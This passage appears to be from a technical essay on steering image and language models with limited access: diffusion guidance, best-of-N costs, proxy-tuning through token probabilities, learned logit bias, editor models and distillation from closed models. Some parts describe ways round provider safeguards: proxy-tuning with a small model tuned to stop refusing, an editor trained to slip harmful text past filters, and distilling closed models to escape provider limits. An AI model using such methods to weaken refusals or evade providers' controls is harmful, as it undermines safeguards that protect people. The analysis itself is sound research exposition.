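The user can also leave the loop alone and look for starting noise that leads to the image she wants. She generates an image, measures how far it falls short, runs gradients back to the starting noise, adjusts the noise and tries again. If *J* measures the shortfall and the loop has 50 steps, the gradient is a long product:

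∂*J*/∂*x*₅₀ = ∂*J*/∂*x*₀ · ∂*x*₀/∂*x*₁ · … · ∂*x*₄₉/∂*x*₅₀

Software has to store or recompute every step to evaluate this, and a product with so many factors can grow out of control. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, keep only the two ends:

∂*J*/∂*x*₀ · ∂*x*₄₉/∂*x*₅₀

This is an approximation because it treats the noise predictions at all later steps as fixed, when they would actually change with the starting noise. Dou and colleagues prove a limit on the error, assuming that each repetition of an update to the whole sequence of arrays brings any two nearby sequences closer together.

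On a model that works with compressed images, computing one gradient took 1.9 seconds, compared with 17.1 and 27.2 seconds for two methods that go back through every step. It used 10.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 15.9 and 18.6 for the other two. At those speeds, a hundred adjustments take about three minutes instead of 29 to 45.

The approximate gradient also gave better results. In a test of matching a reference picture's style, it left a style error of 268, compared with 357 and 397 for the full gradients and 464 for the better of two guidance methods. Dou and colleagues suspect this is because the shorter product is more stable. In this test, they adjusted an intermediate array at step 600 of 1,000 instead of the starting noise, because changing the noise lost more of the original picture's content.

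A diffusion model trained only on faces also followed written instructions such as "angry" and "Pixar". It was steered using CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. Hijack-GAN's task models served the same purpose.

The method needs the weights and a reward that has a gradient. If a service accepted starting noise but kept its weights private, the user would have to estimate gradients, as Hijack-GAN does. The user would also have far more numbers to adjust, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 for a standard image, compared with 512 for the GANs.

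### Two meanings of "black-box"

Some rewards have no gradient. A person can say how much she likes a picture but not how her opinion would change with each pixel. Researchers call this a black-box problem, and the hidden part is the reward. Hu, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models*, address it with a method called BREAD, for users who can obtain only a few dozen ratings:

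1. Generate 20 images and have each one rated.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the ratings. This is a statistical model that predicts the rating μ of a new image from its similarity to those already rated, and also gives the uncertainty σ of the prediction.
3. Generate another image with guidance towards a high value of μ + λσ. The Gaussian process has a gradient, so it can stand in for the rater. The λσ part directs the search to kinds of image that nobody has rated yet.
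4. Have the new image rated, add it to the data and return to step 2.

In one example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was prompted to generate a girl in a hallway with a giant sunflower blocking her way. ImageReward, a preference model, replaced the human rater. The unguided image scored 0.31, and BREAD's image scored 1.75 after eleven rounds. Guidance with ImageReward's exact gradients reached 1.61. These results are for a single prompt, and a real person's ratings would be less consistent than a network's.

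Hu and colleagues also tried generating ten ordinary images per round and using the Gaussian process to pick one for rating. BREAD consistently found images with higher rewards, especially when good images were rare in the model's normal output.

But BREAD does not work on a hidden model. The guidance in step 3 runs gradients through the diffusion network to reach *x*ₜ, so the user must have the weights. Hijack-GAN is "black-box" in the opposite sense, because the user has the task model but the generator is closed. Customers of hosted image services face a hidden model whether or not they know their own reward. Hu, Dou, Lin, Ouyang and their colleagues all experimented on models with downloadable weights, so their results do not measure what an outsider can do to a closed service. Picking one image in ten would still work on such a service because it needs only finished images, but it reduces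 only the number of ratings needed, not the number of images generated.

### Why reweighting turns into selection

Ouyang and colleagues derive a version of guidance that needs no gradient of the reward. The user first generates *K* finished images for her prompt and rates them. At each step of a new image, the guidance term becomes

Σₖ *w*ₖ [∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₀⁽ᵏ⁾) − ∇ log *p*ₜ(*x*ₜ | *y*)]

where *x*₀⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*th finished image. The weights *w*ₖ add up to 1 and are proportional to *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₀⁽ᵏ⁾) exp(*r*ₖ/β), so they are largest for highly rated images that could plausibly have led to the current array. The first gradient in the brackets comes directly from the formula for adding noise and pulls the array towards image *k*. The second is the model's own term.

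Ouyang and colleagues prove the formula but report no experiment with it. The full update adds the model's own term to the guidance. Because the weights add up to 1, the guidance subtracts exactly that term, so the two cancel and only the pull towards the *K* existing images is left. With exact arithmetic and small enough steps, the loop ends at one of these images, with a probability proportional to exp(*r*ₖ/β), the same rule that turns logits into token probabilities. The user could get the same result without the loop by picking one of her *K* images at random with these probabilities.

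A related version exists for flow matching, in which the network predicts how fast and in which direction the array should move on its way from noise to image. This version keeps the network's prediction and adds guidance, which is the difference between two averages of the movement towards sample images, one weighted by reward and one not. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and four steps, this raised the average PickScore from 22.30 to 23.14, although a separate aesthetic rating barely changed, from 6.519 to 6.528. The user still has to add the correction inside the sampling loop.

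### What selection costs

Anyone who can obtain finished images can generate *N* of them and keep the best, a method known as best-of-*N*. It works on any model and with any reward, including a person's taste. If each image independently meets the condition with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* images does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of success, the user needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

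rounded up. When 5% of images qualify, that comes to 59. When the image has to meet three independent conditions of this kind, *p* falls to 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and the user needs almost 24,000. The table adds the cost and time for an imaginary service that charges four cents per image and allows five images a minute.

| Conditions, each met by 5% of images | Images for a 95% chance | Cost | Time |
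|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59 | $2.36 | 12 minutes |
| Two | 1,197 | $48 | 4 hours |
| Three | 23,965 | $959 | 80 hours |

A hobbyist will pay for the request in the first row and perhaps the one in the second. A company might pay for the third if it needs one image, but not a thousand. Price and rate limits therefore hardly affect simple requests, but they keep most customers from getting rare combinations, even though no rule forbids those combinations.

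Higher resolution adds to the cost. According to Magnific's *OpenAI GPT Image 2*, a reseller's page, the customer pays for every image in a request, and four images at 4K cost twelve times as much as one at 1K, or three times as much per image. Searching at 1K is cheaper, but the customer then has to enlarge the chosen image with other software or hope that the service can reproduce it at 4K. Midjourney's ban on automated use rules out the longer searches.

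Someone also has to check the pictures. At two seconds each, looking through 24,000 takes more than thirteen hours. A classifier can do it instead, but its false positives matter because only about three of the 24,000 pictures will meet all the conditions. If it wrongly accepts one unsuitable picture in a thousand, it will pass about 24 of them along with the suitable ones, and a person can sort these out in a minute. If it wrongly accepts one in twenty, it will pass about 1,200 unsuitable pictures.

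The conditions may not be independent. Older people in celebrity photographs wear glasses more often, so "old with glasses" takes fewer attempts than the table suggests, and "young with glasses" may take more. A better prompt is usually the most effective way to reduce the number of attempts. If it raises the share of suitable images from 5% to 50%, five attempts are enough. Selection takes many more attempts when the words for a condition have little effect on the images, or when the service refuses them.

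### What editing gives back

Hosted services can restore some of the lost control by accepting pictures as input. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes uploaded images and "multi-turn editing", in which the customer changes a picture over several requests. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* also describes markup, in which the customer draws on a transparent layer the same size as the picture and uploads that layer to direct an edit.

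With these inputs, a customer can ask for the face from the first section to be solemn and then smiling. She can upload a sketch for the layout and a photograph for the style, a task Ctrl-X performs using internal features. She can also start from a photograph of a real person, which was difficult for someone who controlled only a GAN's latent.

Editing also reduces the number of images the customer needs, because she no longer has to meet every condition in a single attempt. Suppose she generates images until one meets the first condition, then edits it to meet the second, and then the third. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and leaves the earlier conditions intact, 80 attempts per condition give her a 95% chance of meeting all three. That is 240 images instead of 24,000, or $9.60 at the imaginary service. Even if half of the successful edits spoil an earlier condition, about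 400 images are enough.

The provider still decides how precise this control can be. For edits with GPT-Image-2.6, OpenAI tells developers to leave out `input_fidelity`, a setting that adjusted how closely earlier models followed the uploaded picture. The customer can ask in words for a smaller change, but she cannot set the guidance strength or choose the step at which guidance begins. The provider also receives the photograph, the markup and the instruction before returning anything, so it can refuse an edit that someone with the weights could make in private.

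## Steering a language model through its token probabilities

A user who can read or add to the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens can steer the text as it is generated. Customers of hosted image services cannot intervene like this while a picture is being generated. With this access, the user can get much of the effect of fine-tuning without seeing the large model's weights. How much depends on how many scores the provider returns and what it lets the user send back.

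### Proxy-tuning

Suppose a company rents out a large base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a customer wants it to follow instructions. She can't fine-tune it, but she can download and fine-tune a small model. Proxy-tuning, introduced in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), applies the change that fine-tuning made in the small model to the large one.

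At each step, three models read the same text: the large model, the small model before tuning and the small model after tuning. Each produces a list of logits *s*, and software combines them:

*p* = softmax(*s*_large + *s*_tuned − *s*_untuned)

Softmax is the conversion of logits into probabilities given in the first section. The software draws a token from *p*, adds it to the text that all three models read, and repeats. With a vocabulary of three tokens, one step might look like this:

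| Token | Large model | Small, tuned | Small, untuned | Sum | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.114 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.245 | 0.844 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.042 |

Tuning lowered the small model's score for token A by 1 and raised its score for token B by 2. Adding the same changes to the large model's scores makes B the most likely token, although A scored highest in the large model alone. The method resembles classifier-free guidance for diffusion models, which also steers with the difference between two outputs.

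The customer can steer the model equally well with logits or with log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The log-probabilities are the logits minus a number that is the same for every token, and that number cancels out in the softmax.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the sum can be regrouped as *s*_tuned + (*s*_large − *s*_untuned). This version starts from the small tuned model and adds whatever the large model learned from its greater size. If size doesn't help with a task, the customer may as well use the small tuned model alone.

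### Results on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. The scores are dated, but the differences between them still show what the method can do. In the main experiment, they used the 7-billion-weight (7B) chat model and its untuned version to steer the 70B base model. The last column gives the share of the gap between the 70B base model and Meta's own 70B chat model that proxy-tuning closed.

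| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Grade-school maths (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Toxic replies (%, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
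| Misleading questions, open answers (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Liu and colleagues report an average of 88.1%, though the rounded scores here give about 87%. Results varied widely across tasks. Proxy-tuning beat direct tuning on open-ended answers to misleading questions but closed only about half of the gap in maths.

It also makes the method look better than it is, because the base model followed instructions so badly that almost any chat model would have looked good beside it. Using the 7B chat model alone would have closed about 76% of the same gap. Access to the 70B model's probabilities added about 11 percentage points.

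The large model contributed more when Liu and colleagues tuned the small one for a single task. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 7,500 maths problems, after which it solved 40.6% of the test problems by itself. The 70B base model solved 53.9% when steered by the small model, and a 70B model tuned directly on the same problems solved 67.9%. Proxy-tuning nearly matched direct tuning on trivia questions, where the 7B model tuned for that task scored 55.8%, the steered 70B model 62.7% and the directly tuned 70B model 63.1%.

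Steering was less effective for code. A 7B model specialised in Python solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark when given ten attempts at each. Using it to steer the 70B base model raised this to 70.7%, while tuning the 70B model directly gave 89.2%. On a second benchmark, the steered 70B model scored 50.6%, below the small specialist's 53.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a model has specialised. A customer who wants a coding model therefore gains almost nothing from access to the larger model's token probabilities.

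In worked maths solutions, proxy-tuning the 13B model raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model has to set up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it only has to fill in the answer. On misleading questions, the tokens whose probability rose most came from stock phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". The small model mostly transfers style and ways of approaching a problem, while the large one supplies the facts.

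A user can also control the strength of the steering by multiplying the difference between the small models by a number α. As α rose from 0.2 to 2, answers to misleading questions became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. Above 0.4, the model increasingly declined to answer.

Liu and colleagues added refusals to a base model that had none, but the same method can also reduce refusals. If someone fine-tunes a small model until it stops refusing, adding the resulting change in its scores to the large model's scores makes the large model refuse less too, though the experiments on Llama 2 do not show by how much. A provider that returns full probabilities therefore gives up some control over what the model will refuse.

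### What proxy-tuning requires from an API

Llama 2's weights are public, so these experiments only simulate a closed model. To use the method on a real hosted service, a customer needs scores for every token in the vocabulary, a way to make the model continue from a half-written answer, and a small model that divides text into the same tokens as the large one.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also always began a new reply, so customers could not add a token and ask for the next. The researchers therefore used multiple-choice questions, whose whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). Only those four letters counted, so differences between the models' vocabularies did not matter.

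The test had 3,531 questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023, and GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. The small tuned model was a 7B Llama model trained on articles that a Google search returned for each question. It scored 28.4% before this training and 37.2% after. Although both versions were much weaker than GPT-3.5, steering with them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

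The gain is statistically solid but has little practical use. The articles came from searches on the test questions themselves, which is more help than a customer would normally have. A customer who has the right article can paste it into the prompt, which doesn't require token probabilities.

A cap on the number of returned tokens does the most damage where proxy-tuning is most useful. In the maths experiment, more than 99.7% of the steered models' answers stated the result after four hash signs, a format that only the small model had learned. Proxy-tuning can move a token like this from near the bottom of the large model's list to the top. If the service returns only the top five or twenty tokens, the customer doesn't get this token's score and can't tell whether it should rank first after steering.

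A customer can get around this if the service accepts a logit bias, a number she chooses to add to the logits of particular tokens. She computes *s*_tuned − *s*_untuned on her own machine and sends the result as the bias for the next token. The provider's software adds it to the model's logits, so she doesn't need to see any probabilities. But the service must also continue half-written answers and accept a bias on enough tokens.

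Either way, each token takes a separate request that includes all the text so far. For a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 500, the requests total about 375,000 input tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a service would charge about $3.77 for the steered answer and three cents for an ordinary one. If it discounted repeated input by 90%, as OpenAI does, the steered answer might cost 40 cents. A researcher can afford that for a few hundred answers, but a business with a million customers can't. The provider could also easily notice 500 one-token requests in a row.

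### Steering across different vocabularies

The requirement for a shared vocabulary used to rule out most pairs of models. If one model treats "hypothesis" as a single token and another splits it in two, their lists of scores differ in length and meaning and can't be added. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by making every model predict bytes. Computers store text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character typically takes three.

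Feeding the model text cut into single letters does not work. In Hayase and colleagues' example, the small model OLMo 2 1B gives " world" a probability of 3% after "Hello". If the text already reads "Hello wor", it gives "ld" a probability of only 0.05%, because in training it always received " world" as one token.

Hayase and colleagues instead list every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, where only the last token may run past the end. They compute each sequence's probability and add up the probabilities of sequences with the same next byte. Suppose the text ends in "hypot", and the model gives "hypothesis" a probability of 0.03, "hypothetical" 0.01 and "hypotenuse" 0.01. The first two continue with "h" and account for 0.04 of the total 0.05, so the probability of "h" as the next byte is 80%. The list stays short because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens,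 has only one valid way to divide everything except the last few letters.

Once all three models predict bytes, proxy-tuning works as before. Hayase and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of OLMo 2 1B, which has a different tokenizer:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Llama 3.1 8B steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate, %) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
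| Grade-school maths (% correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge (% correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The steered model did far better in maths and general knowledge than either of the models it combines, so the large model clearly contributed. The steered model only matched the small one at following instructions. The comparison leaves out a directly tuned Llama 3.1, so it doesn't show how much of the gain from direct tuning the method achieved.

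Byte-level steering lets a customer of a closed service use almost any small model, since most open-weight models have the kind of tokenizer the method supports. But it makes the other obstacles worse. English text has about 4.5 characters per token, so she needs four or five times as many steps, and at each step she may need scores for the whole vocabulary after more than one version of the text. Hayase and colleagues worked with downloaded models, where this takes only computing time.

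### Learning one fixed bias

Proxy-tuning calculates a new correction for every token the model generates. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that adds the same correction to the logits at every step. The correction is a list of numbers δ, one for each token in the vocabulary. To learn δ, the user needs no small model, only a way to score finished answers, such as an answer key.

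Cohen and colleagues start from the ideal correction for a user who wants answers with a high reward *r* without moving too far from the model's normal behaviour. This correction reweights each complete answer by exp(*r*/τ). It is the same rule as for images in the section on diffusion models, with τ in place of β.

For a language model, the rule is exactly equivalent to a correction to the logits at each step. Given the prompt *x* and the text so far, let *Z*(*y*) be the average of exp(*r*/τ) over all the ways the model might finish its answer if the next token is *y*. The ideal correction adds log *Z*(*y*) to the logit of *y*, which makes tokens that tend to lead to good answers more likely.

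The ideal correction changes with the prompt and the text so far. A fixed list can replace it without loss only if

log *Z*(*y*) = δ(*y*) + *c*

at every step, where *c* may depend on the prompt and the text so far but must be the same for all tokens. A token would have to be equally helpful, relative to the others, wherever it might occur. That is roughly true of formatting. It is false of the digit 7, which is right in one problem and wrong in the next. Even a token that ends the answer fits only loosely, since it helps after the result and does damage before it.

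To estimate δ, the user has the unmodified model answer *N* prompts, scores the answers and picks *P* random positions in each. For each token *y* she computes

*Ẑ*(*y*) = (1/*NP*) Σ exp(*r*/τ) / π(*y*)

where the sum covers the chosen positions at which the model actually wrote *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability it gave *y* there. Dividing by π(*y*) stops common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common. In the accuracy experiments, exp(*r*/τ) was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

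Suppose there are 100 chosen positions. "Therefore" occurs at two of them, both in correct answers, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Its estimate is (2 + 10)/100 = 0.12. "Perhaps" also occurs twice with the same probabilities, but the second time in a wrong answer, so its estimate is 2/100 = 0.02. The user adds a small constant, say 0.05, to each estimate and takes logarithms. "Therefore" ends up with a bias 0.89 higher than that of "Perhaps", which multiplies its odds against "Perhaps" by 2.4 at every step. (A last operation shifts the whole list so that it averages zero, which changes no probability.)

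To estimate δ, the user needs only the probability of each token the model wrote. After that, she needs no probabilities, as long as the service accepts the bias. Proxy-tuning requires much more access.

It is also a much weaker tool. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a set of 5,000 competition maths problems rose from 30.30% to 33.14%. On a test of 45 difficult science questions, it rose from 22.20% to 28.90%, but that is only three more correct answers, and guessing among four options would score 25%. Training an adapter on the same model, which requires the weights, got one more question right than that.

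Cohen and colleagues also trained the bias to shorten answers. On the maths problems, Llama's average answer fell from 941 tokens to 864 and Gemma 2 9B's from 316 to 299, while Qwen3 4B's barely changed. An adapter cut Llama's average to 466 tokens. A stronger bias shortened answers further, but eventually the model stopped before finishing the problem.

The learned bias mostly affected presentation. It favoured mathematical notation, tidy layout and a clear ending, and discouraged restating the question or turning the answer into a lesson. It can't indicate which theorem to use. Some of its entries are also noise, because a single chance appearance of a token with a probability of 0.001 counts a thousand times as much as one appearance of a token with a probability of 1.

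Cohen and colleagues prove a minimum gain for any fixed bias. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

gain ≥ *V*₀(1 − e^(−1/τ)) − ε√(*T*/8)

Here *V*₀ measures how much the reward varies between repeated answers to the same prompt, *T* is the length of an answer in tokens, and ε is the largest error from using the fixed bias in place of the ideal correction. For a model that solves 30% of the problems, *V*₀ is at most about 0.21. With answers of 941 tokens, the formula guarantees a gain only if ε is below 0.02. A single fixed bias is very unlikely to be that accurate across a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

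All of those experiments used open-weight models and applied the bias with vLLM, a program that people run on their own hardware. A hosted service would have to accept a bias on about 1,700 tokens, even if the customer kept only the roughly 1.3% of the bias entries that stood out.

### What providers return in late 2026

Providers reduced access to token probabilities after research showed that it leaks information about the model. The remaining access varies by provider, model and sometimes setting.

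In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove every log-probability option from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so customers can't get log-probabilities from OpenAI's two strongest models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the setting, but customers who use it give up the reasoning that makes these models good at hard problems.

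Where OpenAI returns log-probabilities, it limits them to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to a code comment in AI SDK, a programming library. What the API returns can differ from the documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer with reasoning turned off could get the top 20 from GPT-5.4 but received an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

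Google has a similar cap. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a setting on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, that returns between 1 and 20 alternatives for each token. Google Cloud's API reference also lists the setting, but a developer moving to Google's newer Interactions API reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that it was missing there. Google has also set a daily limit on requests for token probabilities. In the older thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reached that limit after three requests.

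The availability of logit bias is harder to determine. Cohen and colleagues cite documentation for it from OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI, but OpenAI warns in its *Create chat completion* reference that support for parameters can differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. A customer who plans to rely on logit bias has to test it on the model she wants, and test the replacement when that model is retired.

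These limits hit the methods unevenly:

| Method | What the user needs from the large model | With a cap of 20 tokens | With text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning of whole answers | Scores for the whole vocabulary, and continuation of half-written answers | Misses tokens that the large model ranks low | Impossible, unless the service accepts a large bias |
| Proxy-tuning of multiple-choice answers | Scores for the answer letters | Works | Impossible, unless the service accepts a bias |
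| Byte-level proxy-tuning | Scores for the whole vocabulary after several versions of the text | Misses tokens that the large model ranks low | Impossible |
| Learned logit bias | The probability of each token written, then a bias on many tokens | Learning works; use depends on the bias limit | Learning is impossible |

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines face none of these limits. Proxy-tuning can still be useful to them, because tuning a 7B model takes far less hardware than tuning a 70B one. Customers of the strongest closed models get only text. OpenAI also doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so customers can't use a custom version hosted on OpenAI's servers.

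### Editing the text with a second model

A customer who receives only text can generate several answers and keep the best, as with images. She can also change an answer while the large model is still writing it. *Controlled Text Generation for Black-box Language Models via Score-based Progressive Editor* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this, called ScoPE. The large model writes a short block of text, and a small model on the customer's machine edits it. The customer then sends the edited text so far back to the large model for the next block. Since a language model tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text, each edit also affects what follows.

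The editor starts as a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. Yu and colleagues trained one on the kind of text they wanted, such as camera reviews. One copy scores text by hiding each token in turn and measuring how well the original token fits the gap. Another copy becomes the editor and learns to replace tokens so that this score goes up. A penalty for repetition keeps it from writing the same word over and over. The editor can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them.

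In the main test, the large model received the beginning of a product review and had to continue it as a camera review, even if it began as a review of groceries or music. Yu and colleagues measured success with MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of real ones and gives a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more alike. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

| Review began as | GPT-3.5 alone | With an instruction | With the editor | With both |
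|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Video game | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Grocery | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Music | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Telling GPT-3.5 what to write worked about as well as using the editor and took far less effort. Combining the two worked better than either alone for every kind of review. Newer models follow instructions much better than GPT-3.5 did, so an editor would probably help them less.

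Editing made GPT-3.5's text less fluent. Yu and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better. For reviews that began with music, perplexity rose from 5.2 to 9.7 with the editor alone and to 7.2 with the editor and the instruction. With davinci-002, an older base model that OpenAI had not tuned to follow instructions, the editor lowered perplexity from 28.2 to 19.9. GPT-4, used as a judge, also rated the edited text more fluent than text from davinci-002 alone in 61% to 82% of comparisons.

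Yu and colleagues compared editing with steering through probabilities. For the latter they used DExperts, an earlier method with the same sum of logits that proxy-tuning later adopted. The task was to make GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, continue negative reviews in a positive tone. An independent classifier judged 62% of the DExperts continuations positive and 64% of the edited ones, after a sentiment classifier was added to the editor's training. Perplexity was 124 for DExperts and 12.6 for the editor. So in this task, a user without any probabilities got as much control as one with all of them, and more readable text. However, sentiment is an easy target because changing a few words can reverse it, which wouldn't be enough to correct a flawed proof.

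Yu and colleagues also had to collect examples of the target text and samples of a language model's writing to train the editor. Training became unstable when the target differed too much from the text they started with. They could train the editor on samples from GPT-2 XL and use it with davinci-002, but for GPT-3.5 they trained it further on that model's own output.

This works only if the service continues the edited text. OpenAI's older completions interface does so directly, but GPT-6 Astra does not support that interface. A customer can still paste the text into a prompt and ask the model to continue it, but the model may refuse or rewrite the edited text.

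Yu and colleagues warn that someone could train the editor on harmful text and use it to bypass a model's safeguards a few words at a time. However, the provider receives every edited block as input, so its filters can check the text before the model continues it. A user who edits only the finished answer keeps her changes private, but the large model doesn't continue from them.

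## Training a second model on a closed model's outputs

The methods described so far steer a closed model as it runs, so the customer needs access to it for every answer. Distillation requires access only until she has collected enough answers to train a second model. Because she holds the second model's weights, she can keep running it even if the provider closes her account, and can fine-tune it for purposes the provider would have refused.

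### Distillation from text alone

The simplest version has three steps:

1. Send a large set of prompts to the closed model, the teacher, and save its replies.
2. Fine-tune an open-weight model, the student, to reproduce those replies.
3. Test the student before and after this training, and test the teacher on the same questions.

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts the teacher's text. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, use the standard one:

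*L* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q* is the prompt, *T* is the number of tokens in the teacher's reply, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3.

Unlikely tokens also change the student more. In the three-token example from the first section, the probabilities were 67%, 24% and 9%. If the teacher outputs the first token, the gradient on the student's three logits has a squared length of 0.18. If it outputs the third, the squared length is 1.33, about seven times as large.

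A user with the teacher's full probabilities *p*_T can train on all of them at once, with this loss at each position:

−Σᵥ *p*_T(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. With text alone, she sees only one token drawn from *p*_T. But the teacher writes each token *v* with probability *p*_T(*v*), so over many draws the average of the text-only loss equals the full one. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes the training data noisier and means that she needs more of it. It doesn't prevent distillation, as it prevents proxy-tuning. The two models don't need the same vocabulary either, because the student's own tokenizer can split the teacher's text.

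### Style before ability

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made the method popular with *Alpaca*. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions and replies for less than $500, then spent less than $100 fine-tuning Meta's 7B Llama model on them. In their own blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. The ratings were misleading, because on more targeted tests imitation closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

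### Why reasoning traces changed this

Both of those projects trained student models on finished replies. Reasoning models, which OpenAI and others began introducing in 2024, write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. The trace contains the attempts, checks and corrections that a short reply leaves out.

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If a student model is trained to answer immediately, a problem with many steps requires more computation than it can do before answering. Training it on reasoning traces teaches it to spread the work over thousands of tokens.

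In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured the difference with DeepSeek R1, whose traces anyone can read. They trained two small student models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on competition maths problems and on physics, chemistry and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

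| Training text from R1 | Qwen, maths | Qwen, exam | Llama, maths | Llama, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Answers and short summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Answers and full traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training on R1's answers alone lowered Qwen's scores on both tests, while training on its full traces raised Qwen's exam score by more than 15 points but barely changed its maths score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for the maths test. Llama solved 13.1% of a set of coding problems before training on R1's traces and 9.8% afterwards. None of the students came close to R1, which scored 87.1% on the exam questions.

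These results explain why providers of closed reasoning models now usually show only a final answer and a short summary of the reasoning trace. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says it withholds the raw trace because of the risk of unauthorised distillation.

Replacing a model's traces with summaries also hurts honest customers, who pay for the hidden tokens but can't read them to find the mistake behind a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median length of 592 tokens and were typically about a quarter as long as the traces they replaced.

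### Whether hiding the traces works

Training on GPT-5.4 mini's visible text lowered both models' exam scores. Qwen's score fell from 28.3% to 27.6% after training on the answers alone, and to 1.6% after training on answers and summaries. Llama's fell from 16.6% to 6.3% and 5.5%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues then used an open-weight helper model to produce a substitute for the hidden reasoning traces. Student models trained on this substitute did much better than those trained on the visible text. The researchers conclude that hiding traces does not protect a model's reasoning ability.

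That conclusion depends on how much the closed model contributed, because a student can also be trained on the helper alone. Zhang and colleagues tried a strong helper, DeepSeek R1, and a weak one, a distilled version of R1 with only 1.5 billion weights.

| Source of the training text | Qwen, maths | Qwen, exam | Llama, maths | Llama, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
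| Weak helper alone | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Weak helper and GPT-5.4 mini | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| Strong helper alone | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
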